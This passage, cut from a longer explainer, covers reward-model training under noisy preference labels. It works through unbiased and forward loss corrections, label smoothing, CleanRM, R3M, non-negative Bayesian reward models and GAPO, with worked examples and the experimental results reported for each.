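This noise is milder than it sounds, because a random grade reverses a clear preference only three times in seven. Replacing a quarter of the labels therefore reverses about 11% of them and turns another 4% into ties. Replacing half reverses about 21%.

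In a second test, the researchers moved labels one grade up or down. Accuracy was 80.8% with 75% of labels moved and 84.6% with all moved. The small effect is unsurprising, because a one-grade shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses the winner. More noise can't explain the higher score, so runs may differ by chance by as much as 4 points, about the same as the loss from 25% random labels. The researchers tested no other method under noise, so the experiment doesn't show that recording grades makes a reward model more robust than Bradley–Terry training does.

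### Undoing a known noise rate

If a developer knows that labels flip at random with probability ε, a change to the loss can cancel the effect on average. Let ℓ be the ordinary loss for a pair when the recorded label is taken at face value, and ℓ′ the loss for the opposite label. We want corrected losses L and L′ whose average over random flips equals the loss on the correct label:

(1 − ε)L + εL′ = ℓ

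εL + (1 − ε)L′ = ℓ′

Solving for L gives

L = [(1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′]/(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, the loss on the recorded label gets a weight of 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, and the loss on the opposite label gets −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. Let ℓ be the loss on the true label and ℓ′ the loss on its opposite. Four times in five, the recorded label is correct and the corrected loss is 1.33ℓ − 0.33ℓ′. Once in five, the label is flipped and the corrected loss is 1.33ℓ′ − 0.33ℓ. The average is exactly ℓ, which is why the corrected loss is called unbiased.

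The correction can remove the bias, but it increases variance and can't restore the information lost to flipped labels. Under the ordinary loss, a correct label on a pair with a margin of 3 pulls the margin up with a strength of 0.05, and a wrong label pulls it down with a strength of 0.95. Under the corrected loss, the strengths are 0.38 and 1.29. These opposing pulls still average out to the right value when 20% of labels are wrong, but the gap between them grows from 1 to 1/(1 − 2ε) = 1.67. The variance that random flips add to the gradient grows by the square of this, which is 2.8 at ε = 0.2 and 25 at ε = 0.4. In Im and Li's theory, noise increases the number of examples needed by the same factor.

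Memorisation is another danger. Under the Bradley–Terry model, ℓ′ = ℓ + m, where m is the margin, so at ε = 0.2 the corrected loss is ℓ − m/3, which has no lower bound. A network that can single out one mislabelled pair can keep reducing the loss by pushing that pair's margin further in the wrong direction. The unbiased loss is correct on average over many similar pairs, but it encourages a flexible network to fit each pair separately.

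The developer also needs an accurate value of ε, and overestimating it is riskier than underestimating it. Suppose a response should win 95% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 2.94, and 20% of labels flip. If the developer assumes only 10%, the learned margin is 1.64, which is still better than the 1.21 that ordinary training would give. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 20%, the correction implies a win probability of 110%. No margin can produce that, so the learned margin grows without limit.

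Forward correction is a safer way to use the same knowledge. It applies the noise formula to the model's prediction before comparing it with the label, so the loss becomes −log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)). With unlimited data and the right ε, this also recovers the true margin. At ε = 0.2, the loss on a wrong label cannot exceed −log 0.2 = 1.61, and when the model favors the correct answer by a margin of 3, the wrong label's gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of only 0.12.

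### Why label smoothing does something else

Label smoothing minimises (1 − α)ℓ + αℓ′, where α is a small number such as 0.1. This resembles the unbiased loss but gives the opposite label a positive weight instead of a negative one, so it shrinks the margins that the unbiased loss widens. If a response wins a share q of the recorded comparisons, the model learns a win probability of α + (1 − 2α)q. Random flips at rate α give the same formula, so smoothing has the same average effect as adding that noise.

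With a true noise rate of 0.2 and α = 0.2, the methods would learn these margins from unlimited data:

| True margin | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 4 |
| Limit | 1.39 | 0.75 | none |

Smoothing is useful when data is limited. The smoothed loss on a single pair is lowest at a margin of log((1 − α)/α), or 1.39 at α = 0.2, so minimising it doesn't push the margin of a memorised pair beyond that value. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that soft labels helped most where the model was overfitting.

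Smoothing has modest benefits in other tests. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained two small Gemma models on 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons without adding noise. Across the four combinations of model and dataset size, smoothing changed accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. On RewardBench, it raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.4 points in three cases and lowered it by 3.4 points in the fourth.

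Robust DPO (Chowdhury et al., 2024) applies the unbiased loss to DPO's margins. *Learning Where It Matters* describes robust DPO as label smoothing, but label smoothing would shrink the margins that robust DPO is meant to restore. The distinction matters when a developer wants correct reward margins, and matters less for best-of-n sampling.

### Why noisy labels don't reveal their own error rate

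These corrections assume one noise rate, ε, for the whole dataset. A developer can sometimes estimate ε from the labels alone. If some texts are so clearly positive that every careful judge would agree, the share of them not labelled positive is an estimate of ε.

This fails when every text can have its own rate, because the data reveals only the share of positive labels. With p for the true probability of a positive label, and μ and ν for the chances that a positive or a negative label flips, the earlier formula for this share becomes

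(1 − μ − ν)p + ν.

Suppose 62% of the labels for a certain kind of review are positive. Several explanations fit equally well:

| Careful judges who say positive | Positive labels flipped | Negative labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 24% |
| 90% | 31% | 0% |

Collecting more labels from the same annotators would make the 62% estimate more precise but wouldn't rule out any row, so the correct reward could still be 0, 0.49, 0.85 or 2.20. To choose between them, a developer needs an assumption about the noise or some labels known to be clean.

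### Estimating noise rates from a few clean labels

CleanRM, published by Pan and colleagues in October 2026, uses a small set of clean labels for this purpose. It works with single texts labelled good or bad, so it would suit a sentiment classifier, but Pan and colleagues have not yet extended it to comparisons. It starts from the decomposition described earlier, whose bias term we could remove if we knew each text's flip rate.

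A small network takes a text and predicts its two flip rates, μ and ν. CleanRM then converts the recorded label, written as 1 or 0, into an estimate of the true one:

estimated label = (recorded label − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).

With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, a recorded 1 becomes 1.29 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.14. Neither value is a possible label, but on average the corrected values equal the true label. A text whose true label is 1 is recorded as 1 in 80% of cases, so its corrected label averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1.

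Next, CleanRM compares the noisy set with the clean set using optimal transport, a method for matching two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. A noisy text and a clean one count as more different if their labels differ or if a language model represents the texts very differently. The network adjusts its predicted flip rates to reduce the total difference, which pushes the estimated labels toward the clean labels of similar texts.

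Finally, CleanRM trains the reward model with the unbiased loss, using each text's own rates. For a text recorded as good, with ℓ the loss for "good" and ℓ′ the loss for "bad", this is

[(1 − ν)ℓ − μℓ′]/(1 − μ − ν).

If both rates are 0.2, the weights are again 1.33 and −0.33.

Pan and colleagues prove that the loss is unbiased if the flip rates are right. They also prove, under strong assumptions, that the matching step finds the right rates. That proof averages each estimated label over the possible flips, while the algorithm matches individual estimates such as 1.29 and −0.14, which cannot equal a clean label of 1 or 0. The experiments are therefore a better guide to whether the estimates work.

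The researchers turned the ratings in three datasets into two classes, set aside 5% of the clean training labels, and flipped each remaining label with a probability that depended on a reward model's prediction for that text. They measured R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
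|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one noise rate for all texts | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM with forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| TrainRef, the best rival | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM had a higher R² than all 21 alternatives on all three datasets. Most of its advantage over ordinary training comes from estimating a noise rate for each text, as expected, since the researchers made the noise depend on the text. The unbiased loss also did better than forward correction here, even though it has higher variance and no lower bound.

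CleanRM's lead over TrainRef, which also uses clean labels, is smaller. When training started from four other language models, the lead was only 0.010 to 0.017 on PKU-SafeRLHF. CleanRM also had a higher average absolute error than several rivals. On HelpSteer its error was 0.163, compared with 0.076 for the best method. This suggests that it avoids large errors but makes more small ones. The main comparison lacks a model trained only on the clean 5%, which would show how much the noisy labels add.

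The method doesn't seem to need all of the clean labels. On UltraFeedback, its results stopped improving at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data. With a fifth of the clean set and a noise rate of 0.2, R² was still above 0.47.

The repair also made the trained policy safer. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on rewards from PKU-SafeRLHF and measured its safety on three sets of harmful prompts. Replacing ordinary training with CleanRM raised safety scores from 0.67 to 0.79, from 0.29 to 0.52 and from 0.60 to 0.75. TrainRef scored 0.75, 0.44 and 0.68 on the same prompts.

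CleanRM treats the judgement of whoever supplies the clean labels as the truth. If experts supply them and value different things from users, CleanRM will estimate a high flip rate wherever the two groups disagree and move the reward towards the experts' view.

### Limiting the influence of suspect pairs

Other methods do without clean labels and try to stop any one pair from having too much influence. R3M, from Bukharin and colleagues, adds an offset δ to each pair's margin and charges a penalty for using it:

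loss = −log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|.

If a label seems badly wrong, a positive δ can explain it away without changing the rewards. For a given margin, the best offset is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0).

Substituting this into the loss gives every pair that needs an offset a gradient of magnitude exactly λ with respect to the reward margin, however strongly the reward model contradicts the pair's label. With λ = 0.5, a wrong label on a pair with a margin of 3 produces a gradient of magnitude 0.5 instead of 0.95, so mistakes on clear pairs do less damage.

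Like a vote, R3M also weakens honest minority choices. If 80% of the labels on a group of similar pairs favour one side, the ordinary loss gives a margin of 1.39, while R3M with λ = 0.5 gives 1.95. The larger margin is an improvement if the other 20% are mistakes, but it overstates the preference if they are sincere.

Adding R3M to DPO raised the win rate against the original model from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. With 800 test prompts per task, these differences could be due to chance, though R3M did better on both tasks. R3M still outperformed DPO when the researchers randomly flipped 10% or 20% of the labels.

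R3M gave offsets to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs, which Bukharin and colleagues take as evidence that the datasets contain some noisy labels. A pair gets an offset whenever its margin is below log(1/λ − 1), so these shares depend on the λ the developer chose and aren't error rates. Agreement between annotators suggests far more noise in HH-RLHF than 1.2%.

In theory, R3M learns rewards as accurate as those from clean data, but only if the share of wrong labels shrinks as the dataset grows. The bound on its error includes a term proportional to that share. If annotators always get 20% of labels wrong, collecting more data doesn't remove that term.

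Duan and colleagues change the structure of the reward instead. Their reward model describes each response with a long list of non-negative features and multiplies each by a non-negative weight. Training starts by assuming that most features and weights are close to zero, unless the data gives enough evidence otherwise. They hope that a weak coincidence in noisy labels won't be enough to give weight to a spurious feature.

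They trained this model on 40,000 comparisons with noise rates from 10% to 40%. At 40% noise, it did up to 16.7% better than a Bradley–Terry model and about as well as a Bradley–Terry model trained with 10–20% noise. It was also better with clean labels, so handling noise may explain only part of its advantage. On RM-Bench pairs in which the worse response is longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for Bradley–Terry.

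### Random flips and flips that follow a pattern

A method that copes with random flips may still fail when mistakes favour a particular kind of answer. Researchers have tested the repairs on quite different noise:

| Repair | Noise in the tests on text |
|---|---|
| Ten-model vote | errors already in HH-RLHF |
| Ordinal model | random grades and random shifts of one grade |
| R3M | errors already in the data, plus random flips |
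| CleanRM | flips at rates that depend on the text |
| GAPO | random flips, and flips that depend on length |

The researchers who tested R3M and the ordinal model added only random noise to text, but Bukharin and colleagues also tested R3M on patterned mistakes in simulated robot tasks. One artificial annotator gave too much weight to the end of each recording, and R3M did better than ordinary training in all nine comparisons. Another made mistakes only on the clearest pairs. When this annotator got a quarter of the labels wrong, robots trained with R3M achieved 16–26% of the performance possible with the true reward, and robots trained the ordinary way achieved 8–21%. R3M was better, but neither method produced a useful robot. This result supports the earlier argument that mistakes on clear pairs do great harm.

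The most direct test on text comes from *Learning Where It Matters* (February 2026), which introduces GAPO. Like DPO, GAPO trains a policy without a separate reward model. For each batch of pairs, it temporarily moves the policy a small step in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin, then measures how far each pair's margin has fallen. A pair whose margin falls sharply gets less weight in the next update, on the theory that its label depends on a fragile pattern.

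The researchers trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF and flipped labels either at random or by length, to favor shorter answers. GAPO had the highest accuracy in both cases. Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, handled random flips, but it did worse than ordinary DPO once 20% or more of the labels were flipped by length. One possible reason is that a method that gives less weight to surprising labels starts giving less weight to the correct ones after the model has learned the bias.

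GAPO's advantage may have little to do with noise. In a separate experiment with Mistral-7B, randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowered GAPO's score on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 35.7 to 27.8. SimPO, a similar method with no protection against noise, fell from 32.1 to 25.1. GAPO lost slightly more than SimPO and stayed ahead because it started with a higher score. The researchers did not run this benchmark comparison with length-dependent flips.
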